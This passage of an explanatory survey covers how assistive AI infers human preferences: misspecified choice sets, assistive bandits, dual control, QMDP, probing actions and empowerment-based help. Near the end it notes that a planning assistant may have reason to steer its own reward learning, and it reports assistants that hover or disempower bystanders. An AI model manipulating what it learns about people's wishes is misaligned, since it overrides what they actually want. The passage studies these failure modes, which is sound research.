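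They prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. Someone who takes tea on 51% of mornings and someone who takes it on 49% behave almost identically, but they rank the drinks in opposite orders. The scale doesn't measure how strong a preference is, so confusing these two people is the largest possible error on it. The confusion does little harm if they choose almost at random because they hardly mind which drink they get, but it matters a lot if they have strong preferences and choose carelessly.

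### Options the person never had

The assistant can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between, as it was when the coffee had run out. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shopper never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

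Mistakes of this kind can lead the assistant to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose the person in our kitchen wants coffee, but the coffee tin is hidden behind the flour. They can see the tea tin, worth 0 to them, and an empty jar, worth −1, so they usually take the tea. The assistant thinks they chose between tea and coffee, and after they take the tea on five mornings, it puts the probability that they want tea at 0.99995.

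Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of the problem in four grid worlds, where a simulated person showed a robot a route to a goal past patches of lava. They gave the robot a wrong list of the routes the person could have shown and measured the reward it lost compared with a robot that had the right list. Reaching the goal was worth 2. The average losses over 24 cases of each kind were:

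| The robot's list of options | Could the person have chosen the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both errors | Yes | 0.00 |
| Includes options the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Both errors | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other exactly because swapping the two lists turns one case into the other. In most cases the wrong list made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row comes largely from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These happen when the person's best available option is the worst one on the robot's list, as in the kitchen with the hidden coffee, so the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

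Freedman and colleagues suggest listing too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. That won't always be enough, because the robot in the peanut example went wrong when its list was too long. They also tested a more human error, in which the person assumed that every demonstration had to end at the goal, so the only route the person could show crossed the lava. The robot inferred that the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava and stopped short of the goal, and it learned a badly wrong reward function.

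### People who are still finding out what they like

All these models assume that the person knows their own preferences. If someone has just bought four unfamiliar teas, their choices over the next few weeks will partly reflect what they like and partly what they have tried so far.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a standard problem in which a person repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. In each round, the person asks for an option, and the robot provides either that one or another. Only the person then sees the reward, so the robot has to work out from the requests which option is best. The paper measures performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always providing the best option.

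If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally makes a mistake, the robot can provide whatever they have asked for most often. Its expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long they continue. If the person is still learning what they like, the same rule can fail permanently. For example, if the first cup of smoked tea is badly made, the person goes back to their usual tea, the robot keeps serving it, and neither finds out that the smoked tea was better. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can avoid this by occasionally serving every option, less and less often over time, and otherwise following the most common request. The average regret per round then falls to zero, provided that the person most often asks for whatever has been best so far.

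Their most surprising result is that someone who makes worse choices alone can be easier to help. Suppose a person enjoys one tea 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, and they ask for the same tea again after a good cup and switch after a bad one. Alone, they will drink the better tea on 75% of mornings and never improve. But the robot can tell from each request exactly whether they enjoyed the last cup. It can keep a tally while trying both teas, then serve the better one whatever the person asks for. This lets it use the best strategy available to someone who sees whether the person enjoyed each cup.

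Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. With help, the person who switched after every bad result had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy for someone playing alone. People whose early choices revealed more about the best option generally had lower regret. When the robot mistook a learner for someone who knows what they like, its estimates after five choices were worse for all five kinds of learner tested. For three of them, the estimates were worse than if the robot had learned nothing.

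The result about weaker players depends on the robot's power to overrule the person. Because the robot decides which option to provide, a request changes nothing by itself, so it is a communicative action in the sense used here. Switching after every bad cup gives the robot useful information, but it is a poor way to choose tea. When Chan and colleagues let the person's choices take effect directly, this strategy was much less attractive, although people who revealed more were still easier to help. In one such version, the robot chose in each round between acting and letting the person act. It learned to try the options for the person, then watch what they chose, and finally provide the best one. A robot trained for people who already knew their preferences skipped trying the options first.

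Few researchers have built on the assistive bandit since. RLHF became the standard way to learn from people, and it usually treats their ratings as signs of settled preferences. The problem also becomes very hard outside small examples, because the assistant needs a belief about what the person believes they like. And the bandit leaves out the state of the world, so it can't represent a kitchen where trying the smoked tea uses up the last of the milk. It is still useful as a warning that a person may refuse a tea early on only because their first cup was bad.

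### Checks before and during use

The errors in this section show up in different ways, and some are easy to miss:

| What is wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Several reward functions fit | Predictions hold in the familiar kitchen and fail in a changed one |
| Mistakes pass for preferences | Predictions hold everywhere, but people object to the help |
| The person cares about something the assistant has no feature for | Every objective the assistant knows explains the action badly |
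| The list of options is wrong | The person does something "impossible", or keeps undoing the help while the assistant grows more certain |
| The person is still learning | Their choices shift after they try something new |

An assistant can look for the third problem while it works. Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a robot should estimate β along with θ, so that its confidence falls when no objective it knows explains what the person did. Earlier we left a robot arm with a loud motor, which somebody pushed aside because of the noise. Suppose the robot knows only two objectives, carrying the mug low and keeping it upright, and three kinds of push:

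| Value of the push | Down | Straighten | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the mug low | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants the mug upright | 0 | 2 | −1 |

With β fixed at 2, a sideways push has a probability of 0.018 if the person wants the mug low and 0.002 if they want it upright. Neither objective explains the push well, but Bayes' rule depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the robot's belief that the person wants the mug low rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Suppose instead that β is equally likely to be 2 or 0, where 0 means that the push has nothing to do with either objective. The same push then lowers the probability that β is 2 from 0.5 to 0.03, and the belief that the person wants the mug low rises only to 0.51. The robot correctly learns almost nothing about the mug, and it can ask the person what was wrong.

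A robot can't tell from a low β whether the person was careless or wanted something it has no feature for. The check also fails when a wrong objective fits well. A taste for flashy packaging explains the peanuts perfectly, so a robot in that shop would stay confident. The simplest sign of a wrong list of options is that the person takes an action that isn't on it. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then switch to a safe default behaviour.

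Developers can also test whether the learned reward function predicts actions it wasn't fitted to. Cao and colleagues stress that the purpose of finding the real reward is to predict what people will do when their circumstances change, so the test data should come from a different kitchen, or from the same kitchen with a leaking teapot. Testing on a random sample of ordinary mornings would not distinguish the person who enjoys brewing from the person who wants the drink. Even a varied test can't distinguish the rational tea lover from the anti-rational coffee lover, because they behave identically everywhere. Milli and Dragan also found that when people are teaching, a model that predicts their actions better can still be worse for inferring their preferences.

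A third check is to build the assistant with one human model and test it on simulated people who follow others. Chan and colleagues did this with all their strategies. The table gives the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with no help, for three of the models they trained on:

| How the person really chooses | Trained for: usually repeats the best so far | Trained for: switches after a bad result | Trained for: already knows the best |
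|---|---|---|---|
| Usually repeats the best so far | 2.13 | −0.60 | −3.95 |
| Switches after a bad result | 0.94 | 3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (tries each option as often as it seems likely to be best) | 0.33 | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours uncertain options) | 1.76 | −1.19 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to the best possible strategy) | −1.09 | −0.28 | −1.50 |
| Already knows the best | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.46 |

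Each of these three assistants did well with the people it was trained for, so all three would have passed a test on those people alone. The assistant in the last column, which relies on the usual assumption about people, made four of the five kinds of learner worse off. The assistant in the first column helped everybody except the near-optimal player, who hardly needed help. A developer who doesn't know which kind of person will use the assistant has good reason to prefer the first, even though the second achieved the largest single gain. All the people in the test were simulated, so the table can show that an assistant is fragile but not that it would suit a real person.

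## Choosing actions that help and inform

Even an assistant with a good model of the person usually has to act before it knows what they want. Its next action changes the task and affects what it learns, and the action that helps most with the task may not be the most informative.

Suppose the assistant in our kitchen is going to make the drink itself. Its belief in tea is 0.5, the right drink is worth 10 to the person, and the wrong one is worth −10. It can collect one piece of evidence before it serves, so it has four options:

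- Serve now. The assistant has to guess, which is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.
- Watch the person's next action. They reach for the tin they want with probability 0.881, and the delay costs 1, so this is worth 0.881 × 10 − 0.119 × 10 − 1 = 6.62.
- Ask. The person answers correctly 95% of the time, and the interruption costs 2, so this is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 − 2 = 7.
- Fetch a mug while watching. Both drinks need a mug, so fetching it is worth 1 and the total is 7.62.

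Asking is better than watching because the stronger evidence outweighs the interruption. Fetching the mug is better still because it makes the waiting time useful, even though the mug reveals nothing about the drink. This assumes that the assistant can't fetch the mug and ask at the same time, perhaps because it has to go over to the person first. If it could do both at once, it would earn 8. The cooking robot BALI, described earlier, did one after the other, fetching the pasta and then asking about the sauce.

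The best option changes with the costs:

| Cost of watching | Cost of asking | Serve now | Watch | Ask | Fetch mug and watch | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 6.62 | 7 | 7.62 | Fetch mug and watch |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6.62 | 8 | 7.62 | Ask |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4.62 | 7 | 5.62 | Ask |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 6.62 | 6 | mug already there | Watch |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | −1.38 | −1 | −0.38 | Serve now |

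The best action also depends on the stakes. Suppose the right drink is worth R and the wrong one −R, with the original costs and without the mug. The assistant should guess if R is below 1.3, watch if it is between 1.3 and 7.2, and ask if it is higher, so it should ask only when a mistake would be serious.

Watching is also worth more when the person is careful. With β at 3 instead of 1, its value is 8.95, compared with 7 for asking. But an assistant that wrongly assumes β is 3 will watch when it should ask.

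Evidence is worth gathering only if it could change what the assistant does. If the assistant is 99% sure the person wants tea, an answer of "coffee" would lower that only to 84%, and the assistant would still serve tea. If the likelier drink has probability p, serving it at once earns 20p − 10 on average, which is better than asking when p is above 0.85. By the same calculation, the language models in Bila and colleagues' building test, described earlier, should have asked whenever their best guess had less than a 75% chance of being right.

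### Dual control

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this kind of problem in 1960 and named it dual control. A controller with incomplete information about a system has to use the same actions to steer the system and to learn about it. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task, can in principle find the best actions. The equation for V(s, b) given earlier applies the same method to an assistant.

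Uncertainty gives a controller reasons both to do less and to do more. Suppose the assistant has to warm some milk by 10 degrees on a hob it has never used. Counting in tens of degrees, turning the dial by u warms the milk by θu plus a random disturbance, where θ is the hob's unknown sensitivity. The assistant's belief about θ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. If it trusted the mean, it would turn the dial by 1. But apart from the disturbance, which it can't control, its expected squared error is

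E[(θu − 1)²] = 2u² − 2u + 1

This is 1 when u = 1 and 0.5 when u = 0.5, so the assistant should turn the dial half as far, which control engineers call caution.

A cautious assistant also learns more slowly. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study this same relation between input and result. If the disturbance has a variance of 1, the variance P of the belief changes to

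new P = P / (1 + Pu²)

Turning the dial by 1 lowers the variance from 1 to 0.5, and turning it by 0.5 lowers it only to 0.8. If the assistant leaves the dial alone, it learns nothing. An assistant that will use the hob many more times may therefore do better by probing, which means turning the dial further than a cautious assistant would and accepting a larger error today to learn more.

Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, explains that finding the best balance between control and probing takes too much computation. Many practical methods therefore start with a cautious controller and add some form of probing.

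### When learning and control separate

In one important class of problems, the controller needs neither caution nor probing. In these linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, the system is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. Suppose that x is a hidden temperature, and that an input u changes it by a known amount:

x′ = ax + bu + noise

If the controller's estimate is x̂, it predicts that the next temperature will be ax̂ + bu. Subtracting the prediction from the truth gives the new error:

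x′ − (ax̂ + bu) = a(x − x̂) + noise

The input has cancelled, so the controller's actions don't affect the uncertainty about the temperature, and probing has no benefit. The expected quadratic cost E[x²] is x̂² + P, where P is the variance of the error. Since the controller can't change P, it should act as if x̂ were the true temperature. This property, called certainty equivalence, lets an engineer design the estimator and the controller separately, which is the separation principle.

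Even here the proof requires care, because the controller's inputs and observations depend on each other. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), some early treatments overlooked that a nonlinear control rule makes the variables non-Gaussian.

The hob doesn't fit the pattern because the unknown θ multiplies the input. Our kitchen fits it even less, because the assistant chooses between separate options instead of adjusting a dial, and its choice determines how good its evidence will be. It gets the right answer 95% of the time if it asks and 88% if it watches. If it serves at once, it finds out too late.

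Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that, for problems with a quadratic cost, certainty equivalence holds exactly when the controller's actions can't affect its uncertainty. Certainty equivalence means that it is optimal to act as if the best estimate were correct. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found an error in the argument and showed that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, by giving an example in which certainty equivalence holds even though actions affect the uncertainty.

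Wang and colleagues show how this can happen in a single decision. If an action changes the information the controller will have but not the expected cost of everything that follows, the controller has no reason to depart from its best estimate. The assistant that assigns a probability of 0.99 to tea is a simple example. Asking a question would change that probability, but the assistant would serve tea after either answer, so its expected reward for the drink would stay the same.

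The same result has appeared in other fields. Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, includes an explicit term that gives an agent a reason to seek information. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that when this term is constant, the theory's result is certainty equivalence under another name, rediscovered about fifty years later.

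### Shortcuts and what they give up

Since exact dual control is usually out of reach, most assistants plan with a simpler and false assumption about what they will learn. The table shows how three such assumptions would rate the original four options:

| | Serve now | Watch | Ask | Fetch mug and watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 0 | 6.62 | 7 | 7.62 |
| The best guess is certainly right | 10 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
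| No more evidence will ever arrive | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| All doubt will vanish after one step | 0 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

An assistant that estimates first and then acts on its best guess ignores the risk of being wrong and doesn't try to learn more. It picks one of the drinks, expects to earn 10 by serving it, and earns 0 on average. With the second shortcut, the assistant keeps its whole belief, so it accounts for the risk of serving now. But it places no value on watching or asking, because it expects to be just as unsure afterwards.

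The last row is QMDP, named after the Q values of the MDP that would remain if the assistant knew the person's goal. It averages these values over the current belief:

Q(s, b, a) = Σ b(θ) Q(s, a; θ)

QMDP wrongly rates watching above asking because it assumes the assistant will learn everything from either one, so it ranks them only by their penalties. It still chooses the mug here, but only because that is the most useful way to pass one step.

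Suppose the assistant can also stare at the ceiling, which lowers its reward by 0.5 and reveals nothing. QMDP gives this a value of 9.5, higher than asking or watching. If there is no mug to fetch and no limit on how long the assistant can wait, it will stare at the ceiling. Its belief will still be 0.5 afterward, so it will make the same choice again and never serve the drink.

QMDP is much more reasonable when the assistant receives evidence regardless of what it does. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, used it for a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks. The person keeps steering, so the robot keeps learning about their goal without having to ask. Javdani and colleagues also expected people to find it frustrating if the robot explicitly asked for information. The robot described earlier that learned from pushes used the same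 approximation.

Hindsight optimisation gets its name from planning as if the person's goal were already known. An optimal assistant looks for one plan that does well on average over all the goals the person might have. As *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) explains, the approximation instead finds the best plan for each goal separately and then averages the results. No single plan can do better on a goal than the best plan for that goal, so this average never underestimates how well the assistant can do and often overestimates it.

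The usual approach in shared autonomy was to predict the most likely goal and blend the person's input with the robot's own plan for reaching it, giving the robot more control as its confidence rose. But a robot that waits until it is confident misses chances to help. If two objects are in front of the hand, moving forward helps with either, so Javdani and colleagues' robot starts moving forward at once.

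They compared the two methods with ten people, all experienced with robots, who used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimisation, people finished significantly faster and used significantly less input. But they tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation). This preference wasn't statistically significant, but it surprised the researchers, because people in earlier studies had been happy to give up some control for speed.

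Some participants let the robot do most of the work and only corrected its direction. Those who preferred blending often steered against the robot, and one disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own. Our kitchen calculation doesn't include these preferences. If the person dislikes help that starts before they have shown what they want, even helping with a mug could have a negative value.

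### Testing how a person reacts

An assistant can also use a physical action as a question. For example, it might set out the teapot and watch how the person reacts. As before, this earns 1 if the person wants tea and −2 if they want coffee, an average of −0.5. If 95% of coffee drinkers put the pot away and 95% of tea drinkers leave it, the reaction is as informative as an answer. After subtracting 1 for the delay, the test is worth 9 − 1 − 0.5 = 7.5, which is more than asking but less than fetching the mug.

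However, the calculation depends on how people react to an unwanted teapot. If half the coffee drinkers are too polite to put it away, the assistant serves the right drink only 72.5% of the time, and the value of the test falls to 3.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a self-driving car that plans such tests. It wants to know whether the driver of another car is attentive or distracted. At each step, the car maximises

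H(b) − H(b′) + λ × (reward for driving well)

where H is the entropy of its belief, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit at a belief of 0.5 and 0 when the car is certain. The first two terms reward the car for becoming less uncertain, and λ sets how much it cares about driving well, including avoiding collisions.

To predict what a test would reveal, the car works out how each kind of driver would respond to its planned movements. Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward function from people's driving in a simulator, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. The car therefore looks for movements to which the two kinds of driver would respond very differently. Nobody programmed any particular test, but the car found three:

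- On a highway, it nudged into the other driver's lane.
- With the other driver behind it, it braked.
- At an intersection, it inched forward.

Eight people then drove in the simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Sadigh and colleagues compared the probing car with one that only avoided collisions and estimated the driver's state from whatever it observed. The probing car assigned significantly more probability to the driver's true state, whether the driver was attentive or distracted. The probing car also backed off when the driver seemed distracted, for example by returning to its own lane.

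The study shows that probing improves the estimate, but it doesn't show that probing is worth the risk. Entropy measures how much the car learns but not how much the knowledge will help it, so the researchers had to choose λ by experiment. Braking in front of another car is also most dangerous when the other driver is distracted, and the probing car doesn't yet know whether they are. Sadigh and colleagues did not ask whether drivers minded the tests, and they warn that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response.

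A later simulation study, *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), measured the driver's experience and overall performance as well as the accuracy of the estimate. Experience and performance were both better with a car that used what it learned from probing than with one that learned passively. But the simulated driver never adapted to the probing. By 2025, researchers were applying active information gathering to groups, as in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025).

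Newer cars may be able to learn about their own driver without nudging anyone. Feng's *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) considers vehicles that can clarify a request, explain a manoeuvre or prepare the driver to take over, and then adapt to the response. Feng argues that designers should judge such vehicles by whether drivers understand them, rely on them appropriately and can act in time. A car that asked a question just before an emergency could learn a lot about its driver but leave the driver unable to act in time.

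### Agents that learned to seek information

Sadigh and colleagues programmed their car to reduce its uncertainty. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, information-seeking emerged without such an instruction. The paper has two jointly trained agents. The principal stands in for a person and knows which of two kinds of object to collect, and the assistant has to learn this from the principal's actions. Each game lasts ten steps, and both agents gain 1 point for each right object that either collects and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

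In the first experiment, the principal and the assistant could both see the whole grid, which had 25 squares and ten objects. The pair earned an average of 4.6, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to play alone and 4.9 when the assistant also knew what to collect. The assistant helped more when each of the principal's moves carried a penalty of 0.4. The pair then earned 3.6, compared with 1.2 for a principal alone, and 3.2 of the pair's total came from objects the assistant collected. The principal hardly moved, but the assistant could learn even from seeing it stay still.

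In the second experiment, the agents could see only one square in each direction. The assistant now followed the principal until one of the principal's moves revealed the target, then left to collect objects on its own. The pair earned 4.7. Following took time that the assistant could have spent collecting, but it had to watch the principal to identify the target.

The third experiment produced something close to a conversation. The agents played on a small L-shaped grid with a single object, and each move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.1. In half of the games, the assistant already knew the target, so the principal would often have wasted a move by volunteering the information. When the assistant didn't know, it asked by moving to where the principal could see it. The principal then moved until it saw the object and answered by taking one more step towards it only if the assistant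 should collect it.

Ten people then took the principal's place in a version where the players saw images of a grid with lemons and plums. Each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone, a statistically significant improvement, but two artificial agents averaged 4.6 together. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant always collected the wrong fruit. The average in the other games was 4.7, so the assistants could work well with people once they had identified the right fruit.

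This weakness arises because an assistant understands only the signals that appeared in its training, and some of those were arbitrary. In the second experiment, for example, the agents always made the same first move within each training run, but that move differed between runs. The paper suggests training each assistant with many different partners.

### Helping without guessing the goal

The mug was a good choice because it helped with either drink. Some researchers have built assistants entirely on this idea, so that they never have to work out what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, train an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much control their actions give them:

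E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

Here A is a sequence of the person's actions and S_T is the state it leads to after T steps. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state, and the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions. If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Suppose they can reach the tea tin but not the coffee. They can make only one drink, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If the assistant moves the coffee within reach, they can make either drink, and their empowerment rises to 1 bit.

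Du and colleagues first tested this in a grid world where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. They compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's moves, using different lists of possible goals. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets:

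| Person starts | Two possible goals, one correct | Two possible goals, both wrong | Every square a possible goal | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a corner | 100% (4.35) | 92% (4.51) | 90% (4.35) | 100% (5.24) |
| In the centre | 100% (2.57) | 55% (3.30) | 50% (2.27) | 100% (4.80) |

Goal inference was faster and just as reliable when the list of possible goals was short and correct. With a bad list, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no more evidence, so neither of them moved again.

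Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft, a game most players find very hard. A copilot could change the player's inputs but couldn't see the landing site. Computing empowerment exactly took too long, so the copilot simulated ten random flights from the craft's current position and earned a bonus if they ended in widely different places. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained with this bonus and 17% of the time with one trained without it. The bonus made the copilot keep the craft slow and stable, though players had less control over sideways movement. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

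The kitchen example has the same problem. Once the assistant pours the tea, the person can no longer have coffee made with that water. An assistant that optimized only for empowerment would fetch the mug, put both tins within reach and never pour anything.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by measuring effective empowerment, which is the influence the person's actions have when they behave as they normally do, rather than the most influence they could have. One neural network predicts future states from the current state and both parties' actions, and another predicts them without the person's action. The assistant earns a reward when including the person's action improves the prediction.

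They also prove a link between effective empowerment 𝓔 and the reward J of a Boltzmann-rational person:

√𝓔 ≤ (β / e) J

where e is about 2.718. If the person has a lot of effective empowerment, their reward can't be very low. The result applies when the assistant looks far enough ahead, every state is reachable, and the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all the states. J is an average over those reward functions, so the theorem promises little to somebody with one particular goal. It also gives only a minimum, and an assistant could raise the minimum while lowering the reward the person actually gets.

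Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. The average scores were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

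Effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens. But an assistant that moved at random matched or beat reward inference in two of them, so these results don't show that empowerment would beat a good goal-inference system. In one game, the empowerment assistant followed its partner's lead. It waited for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, though a second pot was nearly full and filling that one would probably have produced a meal sooner.

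Myers and colleagues themselves raise a deeper objection, that people often want things that reduce their options. Having a child, for example, limits the kinds of holiday a couple can take, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages couples from having children for that reason.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) raises a more recent criticism by showing that an assistant trained to help one user can take control away from a bystander. In its example, the bystander's actions lead to several outcomes without the assistant, but all lead to the same outcome once the assistant is helping the user. In a shared kitchen, an assistant might clear the counter for one person by piling everything in front of somebody else's cupboard. Measuring everyone's empowerment would reveal the problem, but the designer would still have to decide how much of one person's control to trade for another's.

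Empowerment also ignores evidence that the assistant already has. It counts the states a person can reach, however unlikely the person is to want them, whereas the formula given earlier for an assistant waiting for instructions weights each possible wish by its probability. The two approaches lead to similar actions when the assistant's belief that the person wants tea is 0.5, but at 0.99 an assistant that counts options will still work as hard to keep coffee available as tea. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. When the person in their grid world stood waiting next to a block, an assistant that switched to empowerment would have moved the block and uncovered the goal.

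## When the assistant's actions distort the evidence

An assistant that helps before it is sure what the person wants changes what the person does next. That next action depends on both the person's preferences and the assistant's last move. If the assistant considers only the preferences, it will mistake the effect of its own move for evidence of what the person wants.

Suppose the assistant in our kitchen pours a cup of tea before the person has reached for either tin. The person wanted coffee, but the tea is ready and refusing it would feel rude, so they drink it. As before, the drink the person wants is worth 2 to them and the other is worth 0. Suppose that accepting a cup the assistant has served is worth an extra 3, because it saves effort and avoids giving offence. With β at 1, the person has tea with these probabilities:

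| | Nothing served | Tea served |
|---|---|---|
| Wants tea | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Wants coffee | 0.119 | 0.731 |

A learner that ignores its own influence uses the first column every morning. One accepted cup raises its probability that the person wants tea from 0.5 to 0.881, and five accepted cups raise it to 0.99995. But a person who wants coffee accepts the tea on 73% of mornings, so if the learner keeps serving that person tea, this probability still rises on average.

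The correction is to condition the likelihood on the assistant's action a_R:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, a_R, θ) b(θ)

When the assistant has served tea, the update uses the second column. One accepted cup now raises the belief only to 0.576, and five raise it to 0.822. A refusal becomes much stronger evidence because tea drinkers hardly ever refuse. One refusal lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.024, which outweighs twelve accepted cups.

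The state s in the earlier formula includes the cup on the table, but not who poured the tea. This matters because politeness can affect what a person does with a cup the assistant poured, but not with one they poured themselves. Either the state must record who poured the tea, or the human model must take a_R as an input. The model may also need the assistant's belief, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out, because a pedagogic person takes that belief into account.

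Politeness is one of four kinds of distortion, and each needs a different check:

| What the assistant changes | In the kitchen | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| How the person acts | They drink the tea out of politeness | Compare mornings when the assistant serves with mornings when it only watches |
| What the person can choose | It has put the coffee away to clear the counter | List what else the person could have done, and work out whether any of it would have changed the belief |
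| What the person can see | It has turned the label on the decaf to the wall | Show the person everything and let them choose again |
| What the person wants | After a month of served tea, they have come to like it | Remove the assistant for a few weeks, see whether the change lasts, and compare with people who never had one |

Politeness should stop on the day the assistant leaves, but an acquired taste will not.

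### People adapt to what the robot shows them

Hoegerman and colleagues tested whether seeing which goal a robot arm has inferred changes how people steer it. In an online survey, 25 people watched an arm start to move among three objects, then chose whether to steer it or let it continue. Ten others steered a real arm with a gamepad. In half the trials, a display showed the robot's belief in each goal as a percentage. People gave significantly less input when they could see the percentages, even though the learning algorithm was the same.

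Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people who can see the robot's belief let go when the belief is right and intervene more when it is wrong. The reported totals don't separate right beliefs from wrong ones, so they support the claim about letting go better than the claim about intervening.

The robot's human model therefore has to change too. In the original model, an input a_H has a cost, and the probability of the input falls exponentially as the cost rises:

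cost = dist(s + a_H, θ) − dist(s, θ) + ‖a_H‖

The first two terms measure how far the input moves the arm away from the goal, and the last is the person's effort. When the robot displays its belief, Hoegerman and colleagues multiply the effort by b(θ). Effort then has little weight if the robot assigns a low probability to the person's real goal, so the model predicts that the person will push hard.

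Suppose the display shows 80% for the fork and 20% for the spoon. The person pushes one unit straight towards the spoon, which brings the arm no closer to the fork. With β = 1, the original model raises the belief in the spoon from 0.2 to 0.40, so the fork is still the more likely goal. The revised model raises it to 0.55. Neither formula penalises letting go of the joystick, so the belief doesn't change, but the robot takes a growing share of control while the joystick is at rest.

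Twelve people then tried the revised model on three kitchen tasks, such as taking a can of soda to a mug. They needed significantly fewer inputs on every task. The tasks were harder than those in the earlier study, and adding the display without revising the model did not solve the original robot's problems.

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback alone. Their 25 participants used a joystick to stock shelves and sort recycling with a robot arm. The feedback varied, but the arm's inference and control stayed the same. With every form of feedback, on a screen or spoken, the robot inferred the right goal more of the time and switched goals less often than without feedback. Since only the feedback differed, the improvement must have come from how people moved the joystick. Their new behaviour suited the existing learning rule, but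 a developer can't count on that happening. Showing the robot's whole belief about the possible goals improved the inference no more than showing only the most likely one.

A robot's movements can also show which goal it has inferred. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) programmed an arm to favour movements that a person would be likely to make when steering towards the inferred goal and unlikely to make when steering towards any other. In a test with 15 people and a real arm, input fell by 27%, but each task took 12% longer. Less input saves the person work but gives the robot less evidence that it might be wrong. Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the robot was confident about the wrong goal, and they warn that clear, forceful movement towards that goal could be harder for the person to ignore.

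In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the robot influence the person more directly, by varying how it responds physically to the person's input. This both conveys the robot's intent and guides what the person does. If the robot then treated the guided movements as free choices, it would partly be learning from its own guidance.

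### Learning rules that an assistant can steer

Suppose the person wants coffee but picks up the tea tin by mistake on the first morning, which raises the assistant's belief in tea to 0.881. The assistant then puts the coffee away to clear the counter, and the person has tea every day. A learner that assumes the coffee is still available becomes more confident in tea, as it did when the tin was hidden behind the flour. A learner with the correct likelihood stays at 0.881, because the person would now have tea whichever drink they wanted. Conditioning on the assistant's action prevents false confidence, but the person's choices still can't show which drink they prefer while the coffee is put away.

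The assistant distorted the evidence by accident, but an assistant that plans ahead can have a reason to do so if its actions help determine which reward function it will learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this. The paper describes a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that the process gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations.

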